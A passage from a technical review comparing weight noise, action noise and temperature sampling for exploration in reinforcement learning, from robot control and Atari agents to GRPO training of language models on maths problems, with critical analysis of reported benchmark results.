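With action noise, the agent draws a new $\epsilon_t$ at every step, whereas with weight noise it draws $\epsilon$ once at the start of the episode, so it takes the same action whenever a state recurs in that episode.

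Rückstieß, Felder and Schmidhuber (2008), in *State-Dependent Exploration for Policy Gradient Methods*, explain why this matters with a robot that drives straight by default, has limited time to leave a labyrinth, and gets feedback only at the end. Action noise may occasionally free it from a wall, but nobody can tell which of its many random movements helped. A consistent change can turn the policy into a rule like "if wall ahead, veer a little left", and a successful episode is then evidence for that rule.

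Independent noise also tends to cancel out. Over $T$ steps, the sum of independent offsets with standard deviation $\sigma$ has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{T}$, while a constant offset drawn once with the same standard deviation gives a sum with standard deviation $\sigma T$. At 60 steps, the second is nearly eight times as large.

Rückstieß and colleagues measured the effect of episode length on a toy problem, in which a controller with a single weight had to steer a point to the minimum of $x^2$. They added noise that was a random multiple of the state, which is the same as weight noise for this controller because $\theta x + \epsilon x = (\theta+\epsilon)x$. In 5-step episodes, keeping the noise fixed made learning 2.8 times as fast as redrawing it at every step. In 60-step episodes, fixed noise made learning 16 times as fast, reducing the number of episodes needed from 8,050 to 500.

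### Weight noise in deep networks

In *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration*, Plappert and colleagues tested weight noise on deep networks with three standard algorithms. *DQN* trains a network to estimate the future reward of each available action and takes the action with the highest estimate. It usually explores by the *ε-greedy* rule, which picks a random action instead with probability ε. *DDPG* handles continuous actions such as motor forces. One network outputs the action and a second estimates its value, and the algorithm explores by adding random numbers to the first network's output. *TRPO*, a predecessor of PPO, learns a probability distribution over actions, samples from it, and limits how far each update can change it.

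DQN and DDPG can learn from actions that a different policy chose, so the perturbed network can act while the clean one learns, without importance ratios. TRPO can't learn this way, so Plappert and colleagues computed its gradient at the perturbed weights and applied it to the clean ones. Venkatkrishna and colleagues later did the same in their simplest method for language models.

Adding the same amount of noise to all the weights of a deep network could leave some layers almost unchanged and wreck others. "Parameter Space Noise for Exploration" used layer normalisation to prevent this. It rescales the activations in each layer to a standard mean and spread, so that one noise scale suits every layer.

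The right scale also changes during training as the weights become more sensitive. It is hard to guess what a given amount of weight noise will do, so they chose a target for its effect on the actions instead. They measured a distance $d$ between the clean and perturbed policies and adjusted the noise scale towards a target distance $\delta$:

$$\sigma \leftarrow \begin{cases} 1.01\,\sigma & \text{if } d \le \delta \\ \sigma/1.01 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

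The noise doubles after 70 increases in a row. With DDPG, $d$ is the root-mean-square difference between the two policies' actions, and $\delta$ is the standard deviation of the action noise in the comparison run. That standard deviation is 0.2 on ordinary tasks and 0.6 on tasks with sparse rewards.

DQN needs another measure, because adding the same constant to every estimate changes the network's outputs but not its behaviour. For DQN, they turned the outputs into probabilities with softmax and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. They set the target to the divergence between a greedy and an ε-greedy policy, $\delta = -\log(1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/|A|)$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. With ε = 0.1 and 18 actions, this is 0.099. For TRPO, they rescaled each noise vector to keep the perturbed policy within a set divergence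 of the clean one. Matching the distances makes the comparison fairer, since neither kind of noise can do better just by being larger.

The DQN agents played 21 Atari games for 40 million frames each, with three random seeds. The weight-noise agents still took a random action 1% of the time, in case a perturbed policy got stuck. These are some of the median final scores, with exploration switched off:

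| Game | ε-greedy | Weight noise |
|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 250 | 1,310 |
| Enduro | 1,094 | 1,672.5 |
| Bank Heist | 510 | 805 |
| Breakout | 406 | 390.5 |
| Wizard of Wor | 2,350 | 1,850 |
| Solaris | 720 | 400 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 |

Plappert and colleagues conclude that weight noise often does better than action noise and is otherwise comparable. The final scores are more mixed. Weight noise scored higher in 8 games and lower in 11, and both methods scored zero in the other two. But its wins were larger. Seven of the eight were by 20% or more, while six of the eleven losses were by less than 5%, which means little with three seeds. Learning also usually started sooner with weight noise. They single out Enduro and Freeway as games that require consistency, but the final scores in Freeway were almost equal (31.5 for weight noise and 32 for ε-greedy), so any benefit in that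 game was faster learning.

The clearest example of weight noise helping an agent escape a persistent mistake is HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner trained with DDPG. With action noise or no noise, the agent learned to flip onto its back and wriggle forward, and never got past this. With weight noise, it started the same way but then found a better gait. Weight noise also clearly beat action noise that was correlated over time, so smoother noise doesn't fully explain the advantage. On most of the other ordinary control tasks, agents did about as well with either kind of noise or none, because frequent rewards guided them.

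They then used five tasks that give no reward until the agent has made real progress. With DDPG, agents solved two of these tasks, swinging up a pole on a cart and driving a car up a hill, only when they used weight noise. Agents using other kinds of noise never reached a reward on either task. A double pendulum was easy even without noise. On a sparse version of HalfCheetah, the agents found the reward but never learned from it. All agents failed on the hardest task, in which a swimmer has to collect targets.

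The advantage is largest in a toy problem where the agent starts near the left end of a chain of positions, with a reward of 0.001 at the left end and 1 at the right end. In a chain of 20, going straight to the right end takes 18 moves in a row, which coin flips produce about once in 262,000 attempts. One perturbation that favours "right" at every position reaches the right end in a single episode. The ε-greedy agent failed completely on moderately long chains, but Plappert and colleagues point out that the problem suits weight noise unusually well because the best action is always the same. They expect less benefit where the best action varies by state, as in the example of AA and AB above.

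### Learning the noise scale

Fortunato, Azar and colleagues (2017), in *Noisy Networks for Exploration*, developed a similar method at about the same time, but learned the amount of noise during training. Each noisy weight is $\theta_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i\epsilon_i$, where $\epsilon_i$ is random and both $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are learned. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to $\sigma_i$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to $\theta_i$, times $\epsilon_i$. Training therefore raises $\sigma_i$ when moving the weight further in the direction of the noise would reduce the loss, and lowers it when that would increase the loss.

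They tested three agents on 57 Atari games, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is human level:

| Agent | Usual source of exploration | When the weight noise changes | Median score, usual exploration | Median score, weight noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | ε-greedy | Before every action | 83 | 123 |
| Dueling DQN | ε-greedy | Before every action | 132 | 172 |
| A3C | Sampling from a learned distribution | After each update, every few actions | 80 | 94 |

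Persistent exploration doesn't explain the gains in the table well, although they are often taken as support for it. The two agents that gained most drew new noise before every action, so the noise could not make their exploration persist from one action to the next. A3C kept its noise for several actions and gained least. The agents differ in other ways too, so this doesn't show that persistence is useless. Fortunato and colleagues acknowledge that changing the loss may have made the networks easier to train, and they did not separate that effect from exploration.

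The gains were also uneven. Weight noise cut A3C's score from 30,791 to 8,471 in Hero and from 16,544 to 1,324 in Zaxxon. The noise did not always fade as the agents improved, even though some noise-free network always minimises the loss. In all five games examined with DQN, the noise in the last layer shrank, but in three of them the noise in the layer before it grew.

### Noise that real robots can survive

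Redrawing noise at every step can also damage physical robots. In *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020) tried independent action noise on a tendon-driven robot neck and had to stop early because the jerky commands were damaging the tendons. Weight noise is smoother, but they consider it harder to tune as the number of weights grows.

Their alternative is generalised state-dependent exploration (gSDE). It takes the activations of the policy's last hidden layer, $z(s)$, multiplies them by a random matrix $E$, and adds the result to the action. If $W$ is the weight matrix of the output layer, the action is

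$$a = Wz(s) + Ez(s) = (W+E)\,z(s)$$

This is weight noise confined to the output layer. The formula also makes the probability of each action easy to compute, which standard training algorithms need. The agent redraws $E$ every $n$ steps. If $n$ is 1, the motion is jerky again, and if $n$ is the length of a long episode, the agent may explore too little.

Raffin and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated walking tasks, using an algorithm called SAC that, like TRPO, samples actions from a learned distribution. The scores are averages over ten runs:

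| Noise | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,562 | 2,600 | 1,661 | 2,216 |
| Action noise, redrawn every step | 2,994 | 3,394 | 2,434 | 2,225 |
| Weight noise, adaptive scale | 2,834 | 3,294 | 1,685 | 2,294 |
| gSDE, redrawn every 8 steps | 2,850 | 3,459 | 2,646 | 2,341 |

Weight noise did worse than plain action noise on three of the four tasks, and on Hopper it was hardly better than no noise. The comparison may be slightly unfair to weight noise, because all the methods used algorithm settings tuned for gSDE. With PPO, the algorithm that GRPO simplifies, gSDE did better than independent noise on all four tasks. PPO also did better when each parallel copy of the agent had its own draw of noise, which agrees with the earlier calculation favouring several perturbations per group.

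### Posterior sampling

The theoretical case for following one random change for a while comes from *posterior sampling*, also known as Thompson sampling. A posterior is a probability distribution over possible models of a problem, given the data so far. *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018) describes the steps: draw one model from the posterior, take the best action under that model, observe the reward, and update the posterior. In a task with many steps, the agent follows the best plan under the drawn model, so it acts on one plausible hypothesis at a time.

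Suppose slot machine A is known to pay out 60% of the time, and machine B has paid out once in three tries. If every payout rate for B was equally likely at the start, there is now an 18% chance that B is better than A, so posterior sampling plays B 18% of the time. After 10 payouts in 30 tries, B's average is the same, but the chance that it is better falls to 0.2%, and the agent almost stops playing it. An ε-greedy agent with a constant ε would keep trying B as often as before. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) describes this failure to rule out bad actions as a key shortcoming of step-by-step noise.

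Each perturbed network looks like one such hypothesis, but fixed Gaussian noise doesn't depend on the evidence. In Bayesian linear regression, the posterior covariance of the weights is proportional to $(X^\top X + \Lambda_0)^{-1}$, where $X$ contains the inputs seen so far and $\Lambda_0$ expresses the starting uncertainty. With one weight, $\Lambda_0 = 1$ and 99 inputs all equal to 1, the variance falls to a hundredth of its starting value. The posterior varies most where data are scarce, while Gaussian noise of one size disturbs all weights equally, however well the data have tested them. The adaptive rule of Plappert and colleagues doesn't fix this, because it aims for a chosen amount of action noise regardless of what the agent is unsure about. Fortunato and colleagues also say that their learned noise need not approach a posterior.

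Exact posteriors can't be computed for large problems, as *State-Aware Variational Thompson Sampling for Deep Q-Networks* (2021) explains, so in practice the question is how much performance an approximation loses. Riquelme and colleagues tested many approximations on problems with one decision at a time. Dropout, injected noise and training several networks on different subsets of the data helped on some problems but didn't solve the synthetic ones that most needed exploration. Bayesian linear regression on the last hidden layer was more reliable. A better approximation can also help over many steps. In *Posterior Sampling for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an agent that sampled models from an approximate posterior clearly beat ε-greedy versions of itself.

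*Switching Isotropic and Directional Exploration with Parameter Space Noise in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Karino, Tanaka and colleagues, 2018) favours noise in directions in weight space that recently brought high rewards. This beat the method of Plappert and colleagues on two of three sparse-reward tasks and matched it on ordinary ones. When all recent episodes score the same, the agent has no better direction to favour, so it returns to undirected noise.

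### What carries over to language models

Output sampling in a language model is a stronger alternative to weight noise than the action noise used in most of these experiments. An ε-greedy agent picks its random actions without regard to the state, which in a language model would mean inserting random tokens from the whole vocabulary. Output sampling instead draws each token from a distribution the model has learned for that context. The closest precedents are therefore the agents that already sampled from a learned distribution, and weight noise generally helped them less. A3C gained least from noisy weights, and SAC usually did better with ordinary action noise. TRPO is the exception, since weight noise made it learn more consistently on sparse-reward tasks.

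The robotics arguments about worn tendons and jerky motion don't apply to text. Tokens are discrete, so a small change in the weights often changes no token under greedy decoding, whereas it always moves a robot's arm a little. Discreteness alone doesn't rule out weight noise, since Atari actions are discrete too. A bigger difference is that a game can return to the same state, while a text only grows. Within one output, a model therefore never faces the same state twice, and weight noise can only make its choices consistent across similar contexts.

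The experiments of Plappert and colleagues also can't show whether equal noise on billions of weights would still produce useful behaviour. Their HalfCheetah policy had about 6,000 weights, and in the Atari games they perturbed only the fully connected layers.

The method of setting the noise scale does transfer to language models, because one can measure how far a perturbed model's token probabilities are from the clean model's. Drawing new noise for each episode also transfers, since it corresponds to using a separate perturbation for each candidate. If weight noise helps, it is most likely to do so on prompts where every ordinary sample fails, which are the counterpart of sparse-reward tasks. But the results on those tasks were mixed. With DDPG, weight noise made the difference between failure and success on two of the five sparse tasks, while DQN with weight noise never scored a point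 in Montezuma's Revenge.

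## Weight noise against temperature in training language models to reason

Two studies from 2026 added weight noise to GRPO and trained language models on maths problems, with a program checking the final answers. Bai and colleagues found that the noise helped the trained model solve more problems when it had 256 attempts at each. Venkatkrishna and colleagues found that it made the model right more often on the first attempt. These results give each other only limited support, because the studies used different kinds of noise and first-attempt accuracy fell in some of the experiments by Bai and colleagues.

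Much of the evidence comes from the AIME, an American school competition that sets 30 problems a year. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can check it easily. Over hundreds of attempts, a model can also get the right answer by luck.

### One noisy model per training step

Bai and colleagues call their method PSN-RLVR. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a specialist maths model with 7 billion parameters. At each training step, one perturbed model writes eight answers to each of 512 problems at temperature 1. The weight noise typically has a standard deviation of 0.004.

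They capped each token's importance ratio at 10. Average pass@256 over five maths benchmarks was 74.3% without the ratios and 76.9% with them. Plain GRPO scored 74.7% in another of their comparisons, so by these figures noise without the ratios gave no improvement, although one of their graphs shows it beating GRPO from 16 attempts upwards.

A test on Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, compared adding noise to all the layers, to the output layer alone, and to the MLP layers alone (the parts of the network that process each token separately, between the attention layers). With 128 or more attempts, noise in the MLP layers did best. Noise in the output layer alone had worked well in the robot experiments. It may do less in a language model because it changes only how the network turns its last internal state into words, while noise in earlier layers changes the state itself.

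More weight noise helped when the model had many attempts at each problem but hurt when it had few. A standard deviation of 0.006 gave the highest average pass@256 but a lower pass@1 than 0.004 or 0.005.

Bai and colleagues also tried adjusting the noise during training. They began with the distance-based rule from the control experiments, which measures the distance on the previous batch of problems, so a hard batch can set the noise for an easy one. Their alternative adjusts the noise before each batch. The clean model writes two trial answers to every problem, and a program measures how similar the two answers are in meaning and the model's confidence in its tokens. If the sum of these two measures is at or above its running average, the program multiplies the noise scale by 1.01, and otherwise it divides the scale by 1.01. The trial answers slow training by about 8%.

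| Training method | Average pass@2 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.7% | 74.7% |
| Weight noise, fixed scale | 43.6% | 77.1% |
| Weight noise, adjusted after each batch | 42.5% | 75.1% |
| Weight noise, adjusted before each batch | 44.1% | 79.5% |

The better scheduler added 2.4 points to pass@256, as much as the noise itself had added to GRPO. That is surprising because the noise scale could only vary within 20% of its starting value. The tables have no standard errors, and some of the differences may come from chance variation between training runs.

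### What 256 attempts can measure

The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where the model trained with weight noise reached a pass@256 of 81.6%. Bai and colleagues trained models without weight noise at temperatures from 1.0 to 1.7, and the best of these reached 72.7%. Raising the temperature only at test time gave at most 71.7%.

The gap of 8.9 points is less than three problems out of 30. With 300 answers drawn per problem, the pass@k formula counts a problem with one right answer as 256/300, or 85%, solved. Three extra right answers out of 9,000, in three different problems, would produce almost the whole gap. Some of the right answers could be luck, since a program that guessed numbers at random would score about 23% on this measure. Guessing helps both models, but it may help the one with more varied answers a little more.

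The paper's tables suggest the score is unstable. One gives 81.6% for fixed noise with a standard deviation of 0.004, and another gives 74.6% for what appears to be the same setting. With the lower figure, the lead over the best training temperature shrinks to 1.9 points. In the second table, fixed noise with only two attempts also scores lower than plain GRPO on AIME 2024, at 27.0% against 30.9%.

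Bai and colleagues argue that the benefit grows with the length of the answers, because independent random choices have more time to lead a long solution astray. These are the leads of weight noise over the best training temperature, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Average answer length (tokens) | Lead at pass@64 | Lead at pass@128 | Lead at pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 738 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
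| OlympiadBench | 923 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 1,030 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 1,978 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 8.9 |

At pass@256 the lead is smaller on AIME 2025 than on OlympiadBench, and at pass@64 the benchmark with the longest answers has the smallest lead. The tiny lead on AMC 2023 is weak evidence either way, since both methods solve nearly every problem there. The claim therefore depends mostly on AIME 2024, and support for it would largely disappear if the less favourable of the two scores for fixed noise were used.

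The method did less for a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, with a noise scale of 0.001. Average pass@256 rose from 72.0% to 72.5%, while pass@1 fell from 33.8% to 31.9%. In the detailed results, pass@256 rose on four benchmarks, including by 2.7 points on AIME 2024 and 3.7 on AIME 2025. Those results leave out AMC 2023, but the averages imply that its pass@256 fell from about 97.6% to 92.2%.

To test whether weight noise leads to new ways of solving problems, Bai and colleagues selected the AIME 2024 problems that the original model had failed 300 times and the model trained with weight noise had solved at least once. With help from Google's Gemini model, they concluded that the successful solutions usually took an approach missing from the original model's attempts. But this compares the trained model with the original, so it can't show that plain GRPO would have missed those approaches.

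Their worked example also contains a mistake. The problem asks for the probability that, when each corner of a regular octagon is randomly coloured red or blue, some rotation moves every blue corner to a place where a red one was. The failed attempts counted only symmetrical patterns. The successful one soundly split the cases by number of blue corners but, as Bai and colleagues summarise it, found 20 valid colourings with two blue corners, 40 with three and 46 with four. The true numbers are 28, 56 and 22. For instance, it excludes colourings with two adjacent blue corners, although a quarter-turn moves both onto red ones. With the nine colourings that have at most one blue corner, both sets of numbers add up to 115, so the final answer is right. A program that checks only final answers therefore gives this solution full reward, and pass@256 counts the problem as solved.

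### Several noisy models in one group

Venkatkrishna and colleagues learn the amount of noise instead of fixing it. Their optimiser, IVON, keeps a mean and a noise scale for every weight, with

$$\sigma_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda\,(h_i + \delta)}}$$

Here $h_i$ estimates how sharply the loss curves as weight $i$ changes, $\delta$ is a small constant, and $\lambda$ sets the overall noise level. A weight gets less noise if small changes to it change the loss a lot. Because the noise depends on the data, this method is closer to posterior sampling than adding equal noise to every weight. At the start of training, $h_i$ is 0.001 everywhere, so with $\lambda = 10^9$ each weight has a noise scale of about 0.001.

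The methods, together called 3PO, each generate 16 answers per problem but use the perturbed models differently. B3PO draws one perturbed model per step and uses it to generate every answer. M3PO draws four, compares each answer only with others from the same model, and averages the four gradients. C3PO also draws four but compares all 16 answers as one group.

The models were OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5-Math, both with 7 billion parameters. The averages below are over six maths benchmarks, with eight answers per problem, and ± shows one standard error.

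| Method | Which answers the trainer compares | OLMo-3 | Qwen2.5-Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16 from the clean model | 42.99 ± 0.51 | 45.37 ± 0.35 |
| GRPO with rising temperature | 16 from the clean model | 41.47 ± 0.54 | 45.78 ± 0.32 |
| B3PO | 16 from one perturbed model | 42.73 ± 0.48 | 46.19 ± 0.37 |
| M3PO | 4 from one perturbed model, four times over | 43.22 ± 0.49 | 46.39 ± 0.36 |
| C3PO | 16 from four perturbed models | 44.04 ± 0.46 | 46.88 ± 0.38 |

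The noisy methods rank in the same order on both models, and that order agrees with the earlier calculation that a group benefits from mixing perturbations. But the differences are small. C3PO leads GRPO by about 1.5 standard errors on OLMo-3 and 2.9 on Qwen2.5-Math. These standard errors account for randomness in the test answers but not in training, so Venkatkrishna and colleagues repeated the OLMo-3 comparison with three random seeds. C3PO won each time, by an average of 0.89 points.

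The largest gains were on AIME problems. With Qwen2.5-Math, for example, the score on AIME 2026 rose from 20.42% to 26.25%. On the easier MATH-500 benchmark, C3PO and GRPO scored almost the same.

The GRPO runs used a different optimiser, AdamW, so part of the improvement might come from IVON itself, a possibility that Venkatkrishna and colleagues raise for B3PO. Comparing C3PO with B3PO avoids this problem, since both use IVON. C3PO leads by 1.31 points on OLMo-3 and 0.69 on Qwen2.5-Math. This lead is better evidence for mixing perturbed models than for weight noise in general.

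Two perturbed models per group gave most of the benefit, and using 16 mainly sped up early training. Output sampling was still necessary. When each of the 16 answers came from its own perturbed model with greedy decoding, training was unstable, and even the most stable run did much worse than normal C3PO.

### Rescued groups and malformed answers

Venkatkrishna and colleagues compared each method with GRPO prompt by prompt, because a higher test score doesn't show that weight noise produced better comparisons during training. A method *rescues* a group if it produces at least one right answer to a prompt where GRPO produced none, and *loses* a group in the opposite case. The number rescued minus the number lost shows whether the method finds right answers on prompts where the model would learn nothing from GRPO.

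All three noisy methods rescued more groups than they lost early in training. B3PO's advantage then shrank, while M3PO and C3PO kept theirs. The methods that changed only the token probabilities made no net gain, and the rising-temperature method lost far more groups than it rescued.

This is the most direct evidence in either study that weight noise helps on prompts where ordinary samples all fail. It is weaker late in training, because by then the two models have learned different things, and a model that has learned more will succeed on more of these prompts even if its candidates are no more varied. The early results are less affected by this problem because the models are still similar.

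Venkatkrishna and colleagues also counted malformed outputs, which contain no answer that a program can extract and often repeat the same tokens until they reach the length limit. The rising-temperature method, which raises the temperature from 1.0 to 1.4 once the model's output becomes too predictable, consistently produced more of these than GRPO. This fits the earlier point that a higher temperature favours the least likely tokens most. A method that directly rewards unpredictability avoided malformed outputs but produced more wrong answers. Only M3PO and C3PO consistently produced fewer malformed outputs and fewer wrong answers than GRPO.

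C3PO works only within a narrow range of noise. On OLMo-3, reducing $\lambda$ from $10^9$ to $10^8$ made the noise about 3.2 times as large, and the model collapsed, scoring zero. Raising it to $10^{10}$ instead made the noise smaller by the same factor, and the score fell to 41.42, below plain GRPO. B3PO and M3PO were much less sensitive to the noise level, probably because they compute each gradient at the weights that generated the answers.

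C3PO's slower steps also offset much of its faster learning. In maths, each step took 4.18 minutes, against 2.72 for GRPO. After training to write programs, OLMo-3 scored 15.17% on a coding benchmark with C3PO and 13.77% with GRPO. C3PO reached GRPO's final score at step 162 of 270. If its steps were slower by the same factor as in maths, those 162 steps took about as long as 249 GRPO steps, so C3PO saved little time.

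### Equal noise and learned noise

Weight noise in its simplest form is harder to recommend, given the results in an appendix to the 3PO experiments. Venkatkrishna and colleagues replaced the learned scales in C3PO with a single fixed scale for all weights, keeping the overall amount of noise the same. The average score on OLMo-3 was 42.12, below GRPO's 42.99 and almost two points below normal C3PO. The reward rose faster than GRPO's at first but ended up about the same.

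It isn't clear why learned scales would matter so much. Before reinforcement learning, both models were trained on worked examples, also with IVON. Afterward, fewer than 8% of the values $h_i$ differed from their initial values by more than 10%, so the noise was still nearly equal across weights. Starting reinforcement learning from these values instead of a constant made no difference. If the learned pattern explains C3PO's advantage, most of that pattern must have developed during reinforcement learning.

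Bai and colleagues report gains from equal noise, which failed here, but their gains are at pass@256, whereas Venkatkrishna and colleagues tested the first attempt. At the first attempt, equal noise did slightly worse than GRPO in C3PO, as it did in the experiment with Qwen3-4B. Perhaps equal noise spreads a model's probability over more kinds of answer, which helps when the model has hundreds of attempts but hurts when it has one. Venkatkrishna and colleagues consider pass@k a misleading measure of exploration during training, because a model that explores successfully may end up concentrating on what it has found.

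The studies also differ on how much noise a model can tolerate. Bai and colleagues used a scale of 0.004 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. C3PO training from the same base model became erratic at about 0.001, and the published C3PO result uses about 0.0003, less than a tenth of Bai and colleagues' scale. The correction may explain the difference. Large noise would push most whole-answer ratios outside the range that C3PO accepts, while single-token ratios stay much closer to 1.

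Compressing a model also adds noise to its weights. *QeRL* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to models whose weights have been rounded to 4 bits each to save memory. It uses LoRA, a technique that freezes the rounded weights and trains only a small set of added matrices. The rounding error shifts every weight slightly and flattens the model's token probabilities. The paper presents this as exploration noise that speeds up learning.

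Rounding error, unlike the other noise in this section, is the same for every answer and every training step. It can make two candidates differ only by flattening the probabilities from which both are sampled, as a higher temperature would. The method therefore also adds random noise, which starts large and shrinks during training. The program redraws this noise on every pass through the network, which during generation would mean at every token, so the noise may not stay the same throughout an answer.

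These are the scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, after GRPO training with LoRA:

| Frozen weights | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 76.1 | 88.1 |
| 4-bit, NF4 format | 76.1 | 85.0 |
| 4-bit, MXFP4 format | 73.4 | 86.4 |
| 4-bit, NVFP4 format | 83.3 | 88.5 |
| 4-bit, NVFP4 format, plus random noise | 83.7 | 90.8 |

The paper claims that 4-bit models consistently beat 16-bit ones, but only the NVFP4 models do. If rounding error helped by acting as noise, NF4 should help too, since it damages both models most before training. On harder problems, the added random noise lowered the average slightly for a 7-billion-parameter model, from 37.0 to 36.4, and raised it for a 32-billion-parameter model, from 41.4 to 45.6. The savings in memory and time are more convincing. Training ran 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast as with 16-bit LoRA.

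### Crediting the text or the perturbation

In all these methods, GRPO reinforces the text of a successful answer, regardless of what noise helped produce it. How much the clean model can learn from another model's text depends on the loss.

Hao, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies*, give useful evidence on this. Their method, ESRL, creates 16 perturbed copies of a model and has each write one answer. There is no answer checker. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it agrees with the most common answer in the group, and 0 otherwise, so a mistake that most copies share earns the reward. They compared ESRL with TTRL, an earlier method that also rewards agreement with the majority but samples all its answers from one model. These are averages over three maths benchmarks for Qwen3-4B:

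| Who writes the answers | How the trainer uses them | Average |
|---|---|---|
| One model (TTRL) | TTRL's own update | 43.0 |
| 16 perturbed copies | GRPO-style loss with importance ratios | 42.8 |
| 16 perturbed copies | Advantage times log-probability, without ratios | 47.5 |

With a GRPO-style loss, the perturbed copies did no better than a single model. The whole gain appeared when Hao and colleagues dropped the importance ratios. They didn't report results for a single model without the ratios, but dropping them should change little there, because the ratios all equal 1 when a model learns from its own fresh answers. If that is right, the perturbed copies helped only once the loss no longer corrected for them, as the theory of importance ratios would suggest. This also seems to conflict with Bai and colleagues' finding that adding ratios helped, though they clipped somewhat differently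 and had an answer checker, so the comparison is loose.

*Evolution strategies* reward the perturbation itself. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, create $N$ perturbed copies of a model with noise vectors $\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_N$. Each copy answers the same training problems by greedy decoding and gets a reward. They turn the rewards into a score $Z_n$ for each copy, in the same way that GRPO computes advantages, and update the weights by

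$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\,\epsilon_n$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Suppose a model has two weights, and two copies have noise vectors (0.5, −1.2) and (−0.3, 0.8). The copies get rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, so their scores are +1 and −1. The update is $\alpha$ times half the difference between the vectors, or $\alpha$(0.4, −1.0). The weights move towards the noise that did well and away from the noise that did badly.

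The evolution strategies update doesn't use the text of an answer, so it needs no importance ratios and no gradient through the network. It also doesn't need both a success and a failure on the same problem, as long as the copies' total rewards differ. But a lone correct solution has little effect. GRPO would raise the probability of every token in it, whereas evolution strategies only give slightly more credit to a random vector that may have made other answers worse.

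Qiu and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. All the methods evaluated the same number of training answers. The table gives some of the accuracies:

| Model | Untrained | PPO | GRPO, groups of 30 | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
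| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 20.1% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 52.8% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Evolution strategies beat PPO and GRPO on all seven models tested, even though PPO and GRPO were tuned separately for each model and evolution strategies used the same settings throughout. The clearest case is the smallest Qwen model, which is right about once in a thousand attempts, so almost every GRPO group contains only failures. Perturbing the weights still improved the model, and it took just 30 copies, whereas earlier work on networks of a few million weights had used 10,000 or more.

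Qiu and colleagues also trained a model to give short answers, rewarding it only for length, not correctness. With GRPO, the model sometimes learned to output a few nonsense symbols unless a penalty kept it close to the original model. With evolution strategies, it never did this, even without a penalty. They hypothesize that this is because evolution strategies reward whole neighbourhoods of models, so a trick of this kind has to keep working when the weights change slightly.

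The Countdown results show that random weight changes can carry a usable signal on at least one task. They don't show that perturbed models write better candidates for GRPO, because evolution strategies learn differently. The signal may also depend on a reliable reward. When Hao and colleagues used evolution strategies with a majority vote as the reward, Qwen3-4B averaged 49.9 over nine benchmarks, down from 50.5 before training.

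### Groups with mixed temperatures

Bai and colleagues compared weight noise with sampling at one temperature per training run, and Venkatkrishna and colleagues raised the temperature for all candidates. Neither team tested the closest counterpart to C3PO, a group of candidates sampled at several temperatures. The low-temperature answers in such a group stay coherent, while the high-temperature ones vary more.

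Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR*, tested single and mixed temperatures on Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. Training at a single temperature above 1.4 did not work well. A group that mixed temperatures of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 matched the best single temperature early on and began to outperform it at step 95. Mixing removed the need to find the best temperature first, and generation took no more compute than usual.

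The mixture also worked at extreme settings. With one temperature of 1.0 and four between 1.8 and 2.1, the model matched the best single-temperature score of 0.56. With the four hot temperatures near 3, it still reached 0.51. Most text sampled at such temperatures is gibberish, so the model probably learned little from those candidates, whose errors it seldom makes at temperature 1. The result shows that training can work with only a few sensible candidates in a group, but it isn't evidence that the hot ones found better solutions.

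Zhuang and colleagues also varied the temperature within an answer, raising it at tokens where the model is unsure, such as the start of a new step, and keeping it low where the model is confident. This avoids some of the damage that a high temperature does to ordinary words. Average accuracy on AIME 2024 rose to 23.5%, from 18.0% with a fixed temperature of 1.0 and 17.5% with 1.2. But pass@256 on AIME 2025 fell to 40.5%, from 51.7% and 53.3%. Bai and colleagues had seen the reverse with Qwen3-4B, where weight noise lowered accuracy at the first attempt but slightly improved results over 256 attempts.

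Varying the temperature by token was less reliable on a second model of the same size, which had already learned to write long solutions. The model's accuracy dropped sharply after about 100 steps, even though the training reward looked normal. Mixing temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2 across the group was safer. First-attempt accuracy was between those of the two fixed temperatures, and pass@128 was higher than with either. Mixing temperatures thus produced the kind of gain Bai and colleagues sought from weight noise, without perturbed models or extra generation time.

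## Tests that replace weight noise with noise on the output

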